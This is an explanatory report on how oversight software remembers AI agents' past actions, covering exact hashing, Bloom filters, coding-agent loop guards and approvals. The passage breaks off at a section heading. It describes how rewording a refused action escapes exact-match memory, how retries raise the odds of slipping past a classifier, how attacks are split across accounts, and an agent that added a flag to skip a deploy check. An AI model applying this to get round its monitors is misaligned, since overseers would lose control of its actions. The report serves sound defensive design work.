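# Exact-match memory of AI agents' past actions: why reworded repeats escape it, and what the alternatives catch and leak

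## What is a memory of an agent's past actions for?

An action memory is a record that oversight software keeps of what AI agents have done or tried to do, usually with the decision the software made about each action. When an agent proposes an action, the software searches the record for a match before letting it run. The simplest kind of record matches two actions only if their text is identical, byte for byte. This takes little compute and is predictable, but it treats a reworded request for the same thing as new. Looser comparisons catch more of these repeats, but they also raise false alarms, and what they store can reveal more about the people whose data the agents handle.

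### Agents, actions and verdicts

A language model on its own only writes text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools (such as a shell, a browser or a database) and lets it choose how to use them. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs human input.

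The model uses tools only through the harness, an ordinary program around it that reads its replies, runs any tool calls in them and sends back the results. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) therefore treats a reply as a request rather than a decision. Software can check the request before the harness carries it out, and an action memory is used at that point.

In this report, an action is one tool call, made up of the tool, its arguments and the target it acts on. Examples include running a shell command, sending an email and handing a job to another agent. A verdict is the overseer's decision on an action. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses four verdicts, in rising order of severity: allow; warn, where the action runs but the operator sees a caution; review, where the action waits for a person or a stronger automatic check; and block.

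### What a system gains by remembering

The simplest use is to stop an agent from getting on a second try what it could not get on the first. Agents do retry. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a rule checker between five compact Qwen models and the tools of a simulated customer-service desk. When the agent was told only that its call had not run, the five models made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct denied actions. One of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 actions, nearly two per action. Naming the broken rule in the refusal reduced the total to 719 calls for 526 actions, so clearer refusals help, but many retries remain.

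A fixed rule will refuse the second attempt just as it refused the first, so it needs no memory. Memory is more useful when the judge might allow an action it refused before. Many overseers now use a language model as the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If each attempt were an independent draw at that rate, an agent that tried three times would get through about 43% of the time. Real misses are surely not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. As a backstop, Anthropic's system counts denials, and after three in a row or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and calls in a person. The counter doesn't need to recognise repeats, so a reworded attempt that is denied counts like any other.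 But it works only within one session, and it cannot distinguish one action tried three times from three unrelated mistakes.

Repeats can also come from a different agent. In an experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a first agent acted on a withdrawn policy and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent, answering an ordinary operational question with no attacker involved, then repeated the dangerous action in 42 of the 62 runs in which the first had acted unsafely. The agents themselves read and wrote this journal, unlike an action memory in the sense used here, which belongs to the overseer and which agents should have no way to edit.

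A memory can also avoid repeated work. A judgement by a language model takes time and money, and agents send many identical requests. The first version of Yang's system, in *AgentTrust* (2026), computes a hash of each request and, if an unexpired entry has the same hash, returns the earlier verdict without calling the model. Reusing "allow" verdicts is riskier than reusing "block" verdicts, because a mistaken match lets an action through instead of just causing a nuisance. Anthropic describes an agent whose deploy command failed a preliminary check and which tried again with a flag that skipped the check. The two commands may look nearly the same, so a memory that had once allowed the ordinary deploy and did not match flags strictly could allow the second one too.

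Loops are a more mundane problem. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as looping when the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. A hard task could cause both the loop and the failure, so loops may not account for the whole gap. *DeLoop* also tested directly whether a record prevents repetition, using 300 histories cut off just before the agent's next move, with the latest completed call and its result either kept or deleted. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

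Over a single step, that is a strong argument for memory. Over whole tasks, though, the same model, Qwen3-8B, still looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history in view. Chen and colleagues also tried an outside blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. The model still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). An action memory can keep a repeated call from running, but it doesn't stop the agent from proposing it.

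Not every repeat is a fault. An agent waiting for a long job has good reason to check its status several times. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks, and 24 of these 159 runs still succeeded. What counts as a repeat also depends on how similarity is measured. *CARE-PO* (2026) counts a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool and its arguments and result overlap heavily with earlier ones, so a trivial change to a search query does not hide a loop.

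When a person approves a risky action, the system has to remember exactly what they agreed to, so strict matching is an advantage. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets two conditions: a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. An approval that names only a tool or a session fails the second condition, because the agent can use it for a different action. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the action, its arguments and the state of the system at the time, and accept it only once. *Agenra* (2026) describes a similar single-use permit, which the system treats as used even if the tool then fails. In Joshi's harness, a standing permission to run a command outside the sandbox (the walled-off area in which commands normally run) covers only the byte-identical command, so the system asks again if even one character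 changes. Exact matching is right for approvals, and missing a reworded repeat only means asking the user one more question.

Finally, some behaviour shows only across many actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, but acknowledges that examining calls one by one cannot show how they combine into longer sequences. An attacker can also spread a job over several accounts so that no single session looks alarming. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related requests from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a model that looks for coordination. In simulated traffic it caught attacks earlier than a monitor without such a memory, though its advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew.

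### Reworded repeats and lookalikes

Suppose an agent has asked to delete a company's customer data, and the overseer has blocked it. Two more requests then arrive:

- **A** (blocked): `delete_folder /data/customers`
- **B** (the same act, reworded): `remove the customers folder in /data`
- **C** (harmless): `delete_folder /data/customers_tmp`

B could be an instruction to a helper agent or to a file tool that accepts plain language. C clears out a temporary folder that nobody needs. A good memory matches A with B but not with C.

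B is a reworded repeat, an action with the same effect as a recorded one but different text. C is a lookalike, an action whose text is close or identical to a recorded one but which deserves a different verdict. Any matching method can miss B, in which case the customer folder is lost, or flag C, which stops a routine clean-up for no reason and makes the people running the system trust its flags a little less.

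In this example, the text of C is closer to A than the text of B is. C only adds four characters to A, while B changes the verb and the word order and splits the path in two. If a method compares characters and is gradually loosened until it matches B, it will therefore match C long before that. Comparing meanings instead should bring B closer to A, but "delete the customers folder" and "delete the temporary customers folder" are also similar in meaning.

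Comparing the text of two actions cannot always show which one is harmful. Yang gives the example of a command that reads a stored password or key from a computing cluster. An engineer's agent might run it to find out why a service is failing, and a hijacked agent might run exactly the same command to steal the key. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the command, such as who asked for it and why. The right verdict on A would also change, even with its text unchanged, if the owner of the data asked tomorrow for the data to be deleted. Anthropic found a related weakness in its classifier. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but then wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent, in some cases because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

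It is less clear how often agents produce reworded repeats unprompted than how often they retry. Joshi lists as an open question whether models retry a refused action in another spelling.

Attempts to deal with these problems often use four kinds of record. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and it changes unpredictably if any byte changes. Matching hashes therefore catches A when it is repeated unchanged, misses B, and correctly does not flag C. A near-duplicate fingerprint is a short code that tends to match for texts that share most of their characters or words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A cluster is a group of similar records, which can reveal a pattern that no single record shows. Software can also rewrite actions into a standard form before comparing them, so that equivalent commands become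 the same text.

### Why rare events make false alarms expensive

Three rates describe how well a memory works. Recall is the share of risky actions it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the method and the kinds of cases it is given. Precision also depends on how common risky actions are, and it is the rate that the person reading the flags experiences.

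Take a system that handles 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are risky repeats. A memory with 90% recall catches 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds respectable, it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 actions, or about 10,000. In symbols, with *R* risky and *H* harmless actions,

precision = (recall × *R*) / (recall × *R* + false-positive rate × *H*) = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

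More than 99 flags in every 100 are false. Varying the two rates shows which of them matters:

| Recall | False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Even perfect recall would barely improve precision. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for its full classifier on 10,000 real tool calls. That classifier judges each action afresh instead of matching it against a memory, but at its error rates, the same hypothetical traffic would produce 83 true flags and about 4,000 false ones.

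Whether 10,000 false flags are tolerable depends on where the system sends them. If it returns each one to the agent with a reason, the agent usually just retries once by another route, as Anthropic points out. If it sends them to people, the review is likely to go badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. At the average tester's rate, reviewers would stop about 12 of the 90 true repeats, and they would have to check the 10,000 false flags as well.

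One way to reduce false flags is to check fewer actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. In Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the imaginary system checked only actions like these against its memory, it would check about 8,000 a day. If all 100 risky repeats were among them, the same 1% false-positive rate would give 79 false flags alongside the 90 true ones. It is optimistic to assume that all 100 would be included, because reading a stored password changes nothing on the machine, so a filter for irreversible actions could easily miss it.

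## How does an exact-match memory work, and what is it good at?

An exact-match memory gives each action a short code and keeps the codes in a table. Every action goes through the same four steps:

1. The software writes the tool name and the arguments out as one string of bytes, always in the same order and with a separator between them. Programmers call this serialising.
2. It computes a hash of the string. A common choice is SHA-256, a standard function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
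3. It looks for the hash in a hash table, which uses the value itself to work out where an entry would be. A search therefore takes about as long with a million entries as with ten.
4. If it finds an entry, it returns what the entry holds, such as the earlier verdict or a count of how often the action has come up. If it finds none, it passes the action to the ordinary judge and adds an entry with the result.

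AtomCode, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, separates the tool name from the arguments with a zero byte. Without it, a tool `foo` with the argument `bar` and a tool `foob` with the argument `ar` would both become `foobar`, and the guard would treat them as the same call. AtomCode also rewrites the arguments in a simple standard form first, because JSON, the usual format for tool calls, allows different spacing and field order.

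### Why one changed byte is enough

SHA-256 cuts its input into blocks of 64 bytes and puts each block through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining bits. By the end, every bit of the input has affected the whole output. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ in a single bit, but their hashes, which begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3, differ in 125 of 256 bits, about as many as two random numbers would. Comparing hashes can therefore show that two texts are the same, but not that they are similar.

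That is why the memory in the earlier example correctly ignores C, the harmless clean-up of `customers_tmp`, but also misses B, the plain-language request to remove the customers folder. Both have hashes unrelated to that of A, the blocked deletion, and the method has no information about harm. The ordinary judge still checks B and may block it, but it does so without any record of the earlier refusal.

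Two different texts can in principle share a hash, because there are more possible texts than hashes. The chance that this happens by accident anywhere among *n* different records is roughly *n*² / 2²⁵⁷. If a system records a million different actions a day for a hundred years, that chance is less than one in 10⁵⁶, which is small enough to ignore.

With shorter, 64-bit hashes, the same table would contain about 36 colliding pairs. AtomCode uses 64-bit hashes for tool outputs, but it keeps only the last 32 calls, so the risk of an accidental collision is again negligible. An attacker who could deliberately give a harmful action the same hash as an allowed one would get the harmful action allowed too. SHA-256 is designed to resist this. Researchers have constructed collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so neither is safe for a memory that reuses "allow" verdicts.

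Hashing a call of ordinary length takes microseconds, while a language model often needs a second or more to judge it. The results are also easy to check, because anyone who has the text of an action can recompute its hash and confirm the match, with no similarity threshold to argue about. OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection* documents a guard in the company's toolkit for building agents and states that "the same transcript always produces the same result". This usually isn't true of a judge built on a language model.

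### Bloom filters

Burton Bloom described a more compact record in 1970. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all zero at first. To record an action, the software uses several hash functions to pick a few positions in the row, say seven, and sets those bits to one. To check a new action, it works out that action's seven positions. If any of those bits is zero, the filter has certainly never recorded the action. If all seven are one, it probably has, but other actions may together have set those bits.

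With *m* bits, *n* recorded actions and *k* positions for each, the share of new actions that match falsely is about

(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

A million SHA-256 hashes take up 32 megabytes, not counting the verdicts. A Bloom filter with ten bits and seven positions per action takes up 1.25 megabytes and falsely matches about 0.8% of new actions. In the imaginary system with 999,900 harmless actions a day, it would raise about 8,200 false flags a day, nearly as many as the 1% error rate produced. A filter with twenty bits and fourteen positions per action would take up 2.5 megabytes and raise about 67.

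These averages assume that the harmless actions are all different. In practice, agents run the same commands repeatedly, and the filter returns the same result each time. If a common command matches falsely, it will do so on every run until someone rebuilds the filter.

A basic Bloom filter also can't store a verdict or a count, and deleting one entry from it may erase others. It makes more sense as a first check before the full table. If the filter rules out a match, the software skips the table. Otherwise it looks the action up there, so a false match causes one extra lookup and never reaches a person. Most action memories probably don't need even this, since 32 megabytes is very little.

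### Loop guards in coding agents

Several coding agents already use a small exact-match memory as a loop guard, which interrupts a model that keeps making the same call. AtomCode's developers wrote theirs after a model had run the same build check 22 times. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes another guard, for an agent that people run on their own machines and can control through chat apps. huaiyuWangh's *Detect and stop tool call infinite loops* added a guard to Crush, a terminal coding agent. This guard closely follows the procedure above, computing a SHA-256 hash for each step the agent takes and counting the hashes in a table.

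When Google's Gemini CLI first detects a loop, it sends the model a message asking it to step back and check that it is making progress. The second detection ends the run (aishaneeshah, *Implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*). The limit of five calls in the table below comes from *loop_guard.rs* in Koda, another coding agent, whose developers set their limit to match Gemini CLI's.

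| Software | What has to match | When the guard acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Tool and arguments, several times in a row | 3rd call, then 20th | Adds a warning to the result, then ends the turn |
| Gemini CLI | Tool and arguments, several times in a row | 5th call, according to Koda | Sends the model feedback, then ends the run if it happens again |
| Crush | Tool, arguments and output, within ten steps | 6th occurrence | Stops the agent |
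| AtomCode | Tool and arguments, within 32 calls | 3rd call if the output has stayed the same, 6th in any case | Refuses the call and explains why |

OpenClaw's guard counts only consecutive identical calls, so it never catches a model that alternates between two calls. Crush's guard misses this loop too, because each step appears only five times in its ten-step window and the guard needs six. AtomCode's guard would catch it, since it counts matches anywhere among the recent calls. Gemini CLI has a slower second check for loops that exact comparison misses, in which a language model looks for them after 30 turns. A proposed change would raise that to 40.

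Designers must also choose whether to compare outputs as well as calls. An agent waiting for a service to start makes identical calls, and a change in the output is progress. But the output of a build check can vary in its timings or the order of its warnings even when nothing has improved, which is why AtomCode has the second, higher limit. Everruns, a library for building agents, handles this variation by leaving out timestamps, durations and request numbers when it compares results.

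AtomCode once had a looser detector that looked for similar calls, but its developers removed it because it stopped legitimate work. One of the cases they kept as a test is a batch of commands that all log in to the same server and then do different things, such as listing the log folder and checking the disk space. The commands share most of their text, but an exact comparison distinguishes them.

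The other case is more debatable. A model runs the same build check several times and changes only the number of output lines to show. AtomCode's developers count these as different calls that the guard must allow, but if the check keeps failing in the same way, the calls look a lot like a loop. Exact matching eliminated the false stops, but it can't detect this kind of repeat.

OpenClaw has moved in the same direction. An earlier version of its *Tool-loop detection* described a detector for several repeated patterns, which users had to switch on. The current guard makes one exact comparison and is on by default. For Qwen Code, another coding agent, he-yufeng (2026) proposed that the stop for identical calls run even when the user has turned off the other loop checks. These examples come without measured error rates, but they suggest that developers trust exact matching enough to leave it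 running for everyone, which they were less willing to do with looser methods.

Not all developers want a guard. According to a comment in Koda's source code, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead, though a rival's comment is weak evidence of how those products work now. OpenCode has a rule that asks the user what to do when the same call comes up three times, but the documentation for its second version no longer lists that rule among the current permission rules.

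A guard can also stop being exact if it compares only part of the arguments. Koda compares only the first 200 characters. If an agent rewrites a long file five times in a row and changes only a passage near the end, Koda will treat the five calls as identical. Hashing the full text would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

According to OpenRouter's documentation, exact comparison misses repeated calls when the model puts a fresh timestamp or random value into each one, and it also misses a model that makes the same point in new words. Developers can address the first problem by choosing which fields to compare for each tool, such as the command and the folder it runs in. But they have to know in advance which fields matter, and a field they leave out could be the one that makes a call dangerous.

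### Approvals that must not stretch

Strict matching makes a loop guard miss reworded repeats, but approvals need it, because permission for one command must not cover another. The text of a command is often not enough to match on, since a command that runs `deploy.sh` will run a different script in a different folder. According to *Exec approvals advanced*, OpenClaw therefore ties an approval to the exact arguments, the working folder and the environment settings. For scripts, it also tries to tie the approval to the contents of one file. If that file changes between the approval and the run, OpenClaw refuses to run the command, according to *Exec approvals*. It also refuses if it can't work out which single file the command will execute. The project describes the file check as a best effort, since a script can load further code while it runs.

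OpenClaw is much looser when users choose to always allow something. It normally stores the program's location and accepts any arguments, unless the user restricts them. This saves many prompts, but a user who has seen one harmless use of a file tool may have approved every other use of it. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a stricter setting for programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code.

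### The same text in a different situation

The right verdict can change while the text stays the same, and adding the folder and the script to an approval addresses only part of that problem.

An agent that runs `cargo test`, the command for running a Rust project's tests, three times on unchanged code is probably stuck in a loop, but it should run the tests again after fixing a bug. AtomCode therefore clears its memory whenever the agent makes a new edit to a file.

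It recognises only four editing tools, though, not including the shell. Suppose the tests fail twice with the same message because a library is missing, and the agent then installs the library with a shell command. The guard will block the third test run and return a message saying that nothing has changed. OpenClaw avoids some such errors by exempting tools that wait or check on progress, but someone has to mark those tools by hand.

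Another remedy is to make the hash depend on the state of the work. A reply in the Google developer-forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro* suggests hashing the tool name, the arguments and a version number that goes up whenever that state changes. The same call then counts as new if the state has changed since it was last made, which seems right for a loop guard.

Including the situation is risky for a memory of blocked actions, because any unrelated change would make A look new and the earlier refusal would no longer apply. If the situation is left out, the memory will still block the deletion of customer data after the owner of that data asks for it. The software may be able to record who made a request, but the reason for the request is seldom in a field that a program can hash.

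*Synapse-Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with stored advice for agents. In a shopping task, a hint to change a product option may fit the topic but be useless because the agent has already picked the right colour. The system uses simple rules to find up to five hints, and a small language model then rates each one as helpful, irrelevant or harmful in the current state. In 1,308 attempts at programming and shopping tasks, agents succeeded 270 times with this system and 208 times without it.

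The gain comes from the advice as well as the check, and a poor hint does less damage than a wrong verdict, so the figures don't show how well the idea would work for blocking actions. An overseer could still divide the work in the same way, using the table to find the earlier decision and a judge to decide whether it still applies. It would then need a model call for each match it rechecked, and would lose some of the table's speed.

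## How easily does a reworded action get past an exact match?

A judge can recheck an earlier decision only if the table finds it, and an exact-match table finds it only if the agent writes the same text again. A model rarely phrases a call the same way twice, so some repeats escape by accident. Others escape because a person or an agent rewords the action to avoid a match. Storing more wordings will gradually catch more of the accidental repeats, but it won't catch someone who avoids whatever is stored.

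### Accidental rewording

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 office tasks, such as emailing a colleague or finding a free hour in a calendar, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments. Fewer than 5% of the closing messages to the user matched exactly.

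The figure for arguments is the number of field values two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. A hash matches only if all the values agree, so on average at most 69% of the calls could have matched, and the real share was probably lower. For vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", at most 52% could have matched.

Most of this variation was harmless. The models changed search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages, and tasks with more varied arguments were not significantly more likely to fail. This is a problem for exact matching, which treats every such variant as a new action.

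Yagubyan's models are of the GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation, but newer models also reword repeated actions. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models look up facts on the web. The models sometimes issued searches that merely rephrased earlier ones, and did so more often when one model delegated the searching to others. In one case, a helper couldn't open a page and didn't report this, so the coordinating model kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. Instructing the models not to repeat equivalent searches helped only to a limited extent.

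Agents may also get stuck in loops of near-duplicate queries in real traffic. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests, found that repetition in one type of session had risen to about 43% by the ninth step, which is consistent with such a loop. The logs don't record why the agents searched again, and some may have been double-checking.

Rewording may be less of a problem for calls that leave less room for choice, since there are far fewer ways to request a particular film's record than to phrase a web search. *ToolCaching* (2026) reports that over 40% of the tool calls in a movie-recommendation dataset were repeats whose results a system could reuse.

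### How quickly a record fills up

Suppose an agent can word the same action in several ways, and it picks wording *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, independently each time. The probability that its second attempt repeats the wording of the first, and so matches it exactly, is Σ *p*ᵢ².

Now suppose the record holds *n* earlier attempts. The new attempt has wording *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and all the earlier ones differ from it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The chance of a match is therefore

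1 − Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ.

| How the agent picks a wording | After 1 record | After 10 records | After 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equally likely wordings | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 100 equally likely wordings | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One favourite at 60%, forty others at 1% each | 36% | 64% | 85% |
| Always avoids stored wordings | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The row with a favourite wording is probably the most realistic. After ten attempts, the record almost certainly contains the favourite. Exact matching then improves slowly, because each rare wording has to appear once before a repeat of it can be caught. A wording with a 1% probability on each attempt has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300 attempts.

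Ten records also mean that the agent has tried the act ten times. That may be tolerable for a pointless search, but an overseer who has blocked the deletion of a customer folder wants to catch the second attempt, so only the first column is relevant there.

Each free-text field in a call makes an exact match less likely, because every field has to match. If each field independently agrees with its earlier version 90% of the time, a call with five such fields matches 59% of the time, and a call with ten matches 35% of the time.

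The bottom row doesn't require secret knowledge of the record, because someone whose action the system has just refused can guess that its exact wording is now stored in the memory. Adding more records doesn't help as long as an unrecorded wording with the same effect exists.

### Forbidding the exact text

Within a single session, attempts are not independent, because the agent can see its earlier call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this makes small models more likely to repeat a failed call exactly, even though the transcript also contains the error message. The study covered six models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. For each test case, Gumaan chose a wrong call and compared the model's probability of writing it before and after the transcript recorded its failure. The failed call's share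 of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%.

Most of this effect (83%) came from the call's text being in the transcript, regardless of what the tool had reported. So small models probably produce more exact repeats within a session than the independent model predicts, which favours an exact table.

Gumaan then blocked exact repeats of failed calls. This part of the study used one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks in a simulated office with twelve tools and up to six steps per task. The model wrote in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and always chose the most likely next one. Whenever it had written all but the last token of a call that had already failed, the software blocked that last token.

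The model might repeat a call in a slightly different form, which an exact match would miss. Gumaan therefore counted repeats in two ways, once byte for byte and once after normalising the calls by parsing each one and sorting its named arguments.

| Measure | Ordinary transcript | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure exactly | 31% | 8% |
| The same, after normalising | 31% | 8% |
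| Runs that ended in a loop | 29% | 12% |
| Tasks solved | 42% | 42% |

The few exact repeats that remained after the ban were malformed text that the parser had rejected. Because the two counts fell by the same amount, Gumaan concludes at one point that the model "writes genuinely different calls".

An example elsewhere in the paper is evidence against this. The model had converted a distance and was trying to save the result to a file. Without the ban, it made the same faulty call five times. With the ban, it made the call once, then four more times with pieces of the error message attached as an extra argument. Parsing and sorting can't expose this kind of repeat because they leave the extra argument in place. Gumaan describes the example as repetition displaced into paraphrase.

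The 8% is therefore a minimum, and the true rate of repetition under the ban could be much higher. The fall in loops may be overstated for the same reason, since a run counted as a loop only if it used up its steps and repeated an action. The success rate did not change, as one would expect if the model often kept making the same mistake in a new form. Gumaan attributes this to bigger problems in a model this small, such as announcing that it has cancelled a meeting instead of calling the tool that cancels it.

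This comes close to a question Joshi left open, whether models retry a refused action in another spelling. At least one small model sometimes does, without apparent intent. It seems to copy from its transcript, and when one string is unavailable it produces a similar one. It is unclear how far this carries over to large agents, because the tendency to copy weakened with size within each family, and banning a model from writing a call differs from refusing the call after the model has proposed it.

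In one of Gumaan's other variants, an instruction not to repeat failed calls produced no clear drop in repetition, although the model solved more tasks (58%). In another, deleting the failed call from the transcript raised exact repeats to 80%, because a model that always takes the most likely token writes the same thing when it sees the same context. In the simple model, one wording then has a probability of 1, so an exact table would catch every repeat.

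### Copied passages and leaked exam questions

Developers met the same problem earlier, when they tried to stop language models from reproducing their training text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact match it was designed to catch. A Bloom filter stored every run of ten tokens that appeared at least ten times in the training data. If the next token would complete a stored run, the model had to choose another. This is stricter than matching a hash of a whole action, because a short overlap anywhere in the text triggers it.

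The models, versions of GPT-Neo with up to 6 billion parameters, still produced near-copies that differed from the original in trivial ways, even though nobody had asked them to get round the filter. The filter made the output noticeably less similar to the training text on average, but a reader would still have recognised some passages as copies. In unfiltered output, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted approximate copies as when they counted exact ones. They chose the similarity threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that the resulting count may be too high or too low.

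The researchers also tested GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant with an option to block suggestions that match public code. Near-copies got past the block when the researchers deliberately asked for a different style. Some also got past when the researchers only gave Copilot the start of a widely copied text, but those cases aren't evidence about deliberate avoidance.

Researchers who measure memorisation have since moved towards looser matching. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a model is to continue a passage from its training data exactly, and how likely it is to come close. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact continuation had a probability of 14%, and the combined probability of that continuation and two near-copies was 36%. These are the *p*ᵢ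 of the simple model, measured on a real text. In some cases the exact continuation had no measurable chance, but near-copies had a combined probability above 85%.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also doesn't require an exact match, because that is too strict a test when a model reproduces thousands of tokens. It counts long passages that nearly match and ignores short ones, which could be coincidences. Ignoring short passages helps avoid false alarms but misses some real copying.

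Exam questions provide the clearest case of text reworded deliberately to avoid a match. If test questions leak into a model's training data, its test score becomes unreliable, so developers search the data for overlaps with the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the questions and try again whenever an overlap check still flagged the result. They then tested a check for shared ten-word runs, using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. On three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the check's F1 was between 0.82 and 1 for the original questions and 0 for the reworded ones. It was also 0 for reworded programming problems.

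The zeros are expected, because the procedure discarded any rewording that the check could find. The more important result is that training on the reworded questions still raised Llama 2 13B's MMLU score from 54.8 to 85.9. This is an example of the bottom row of the table, with a match rate of zero and most of the effect intact.

Reworded problems also got past these checks when, presumably, nobody was trying to hide them. Yang and colleagues searched a training set that an OpenAI model had generated and found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

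Later work suggests that standard duplicate removal still misses most reworded text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a test question but different text. They then ran the standard removal methods on these pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods together removed 10.9% for one programming benchmark and 0.6% for another. These figures probably understate how well the methods work, because Olmo's developers had already screened their data, which likely removed the easy cases, and because the definition of a duplicate is broad enough to include a more general version of the same problem.

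*K2-Horizon* (2026) still looks for hashed runs of eight words or tokens, and states that this will not find a paraphrased or translated question. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also compares embeddings and uses a language model as judge.

Unlike the text discussed so far, which only has to be read, a reworded action still has to run, so its format limits how it can be reworded. A bank transfer with an account number and an amount can be written in only a few ways, while a shell command can be written in many, and a plain-language instruction to a helper agent can be reworded almost as freely as an exam question.

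### Does exact matching at least raise the cost?

A defender of exact matching can reply that it doesn't need to stop every repeat, because having to reword an action is itself a cost. The judge in the first section, which let through 17% of risky actions, is a useful test of this. Suppose again that an agent makes three independent attempts, but that the overseer now has an exact memory of refused actions:

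- If the agent sends the same text each time, the memory stops the second and third attempts, and the chance that one gets through stays at 17%.
- If it picks at random among ten equally likely wordings, the chance is about 39%.
- If it never reuses a refused wording, the chance is 43%, the same as with no memory.

Nearly all the benefit of exact-match memory comes from catching agents that don't reword their actions. Such agents exist and may be common: a model stuck in a loop, a script that resends a failed request, or a small model that copies its own transcript. Exact-match memory takes little compute and works well against them.

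Against someone who adapts, the reply holds only if new wordings are hard to find or refused attempts are limited. New wordings may be hard to find when the tool accepts only a few rigid forms. Claude Code's rule of three denials in a row limits refused attempts, though it works without any memory of wordings. An attacker who reuses the same variants across many accounts also has to replace each one once it is in a shared table. But where the tool accepts free text, a language model can produce another version with one more call, at almost no extra cost.

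The case for exact matching is stronger when the aim is to save work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested a store of recent search results on records of real traffic. Reusing a result only when an identical query had been made in the previous ten minutes eliminated 35.2% of redundant searches in a question-answering system. A reworded query that failed to match only led to another search.

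The gain from looser matching varies widely. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) compared exact and looser matching on the prompts that agents send to their models, which are not actions but pose the same matching problem. For an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud systems, exact matching could answer about 34% of prompts from the store, and adding a match on structure raised this to 54%. In another test, only 63 of 489 successful matches were exact.

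The looser method also made wrong matches, which sent the cloud agent to the wrong troubleshooting document in 3 of 298 incidents. These errors did no harm because the test included only work that someone could undo. A memory that reused "allow" verdicts for deletions could wrongly approve one that no one can undo.

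## Does putting actions into a standard form before hashing solve the problem?

It solves part of the problem. Many rewordings change only details that have no effect, such as the order of the arguments, and software can remove those differences by putting each action into a standard form before it computes the hash. Programmers call this canonicalization. Two actions with the same standard form get the same hash, so the memory keeps its fast table and needs no similarity threshold. How many repeats it catches depends on how much of each action the software can parse. That is easy for a tool with a few fixed fields, harder for a shell command and sometimes impossible for a program.

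### From argument order to shell commands

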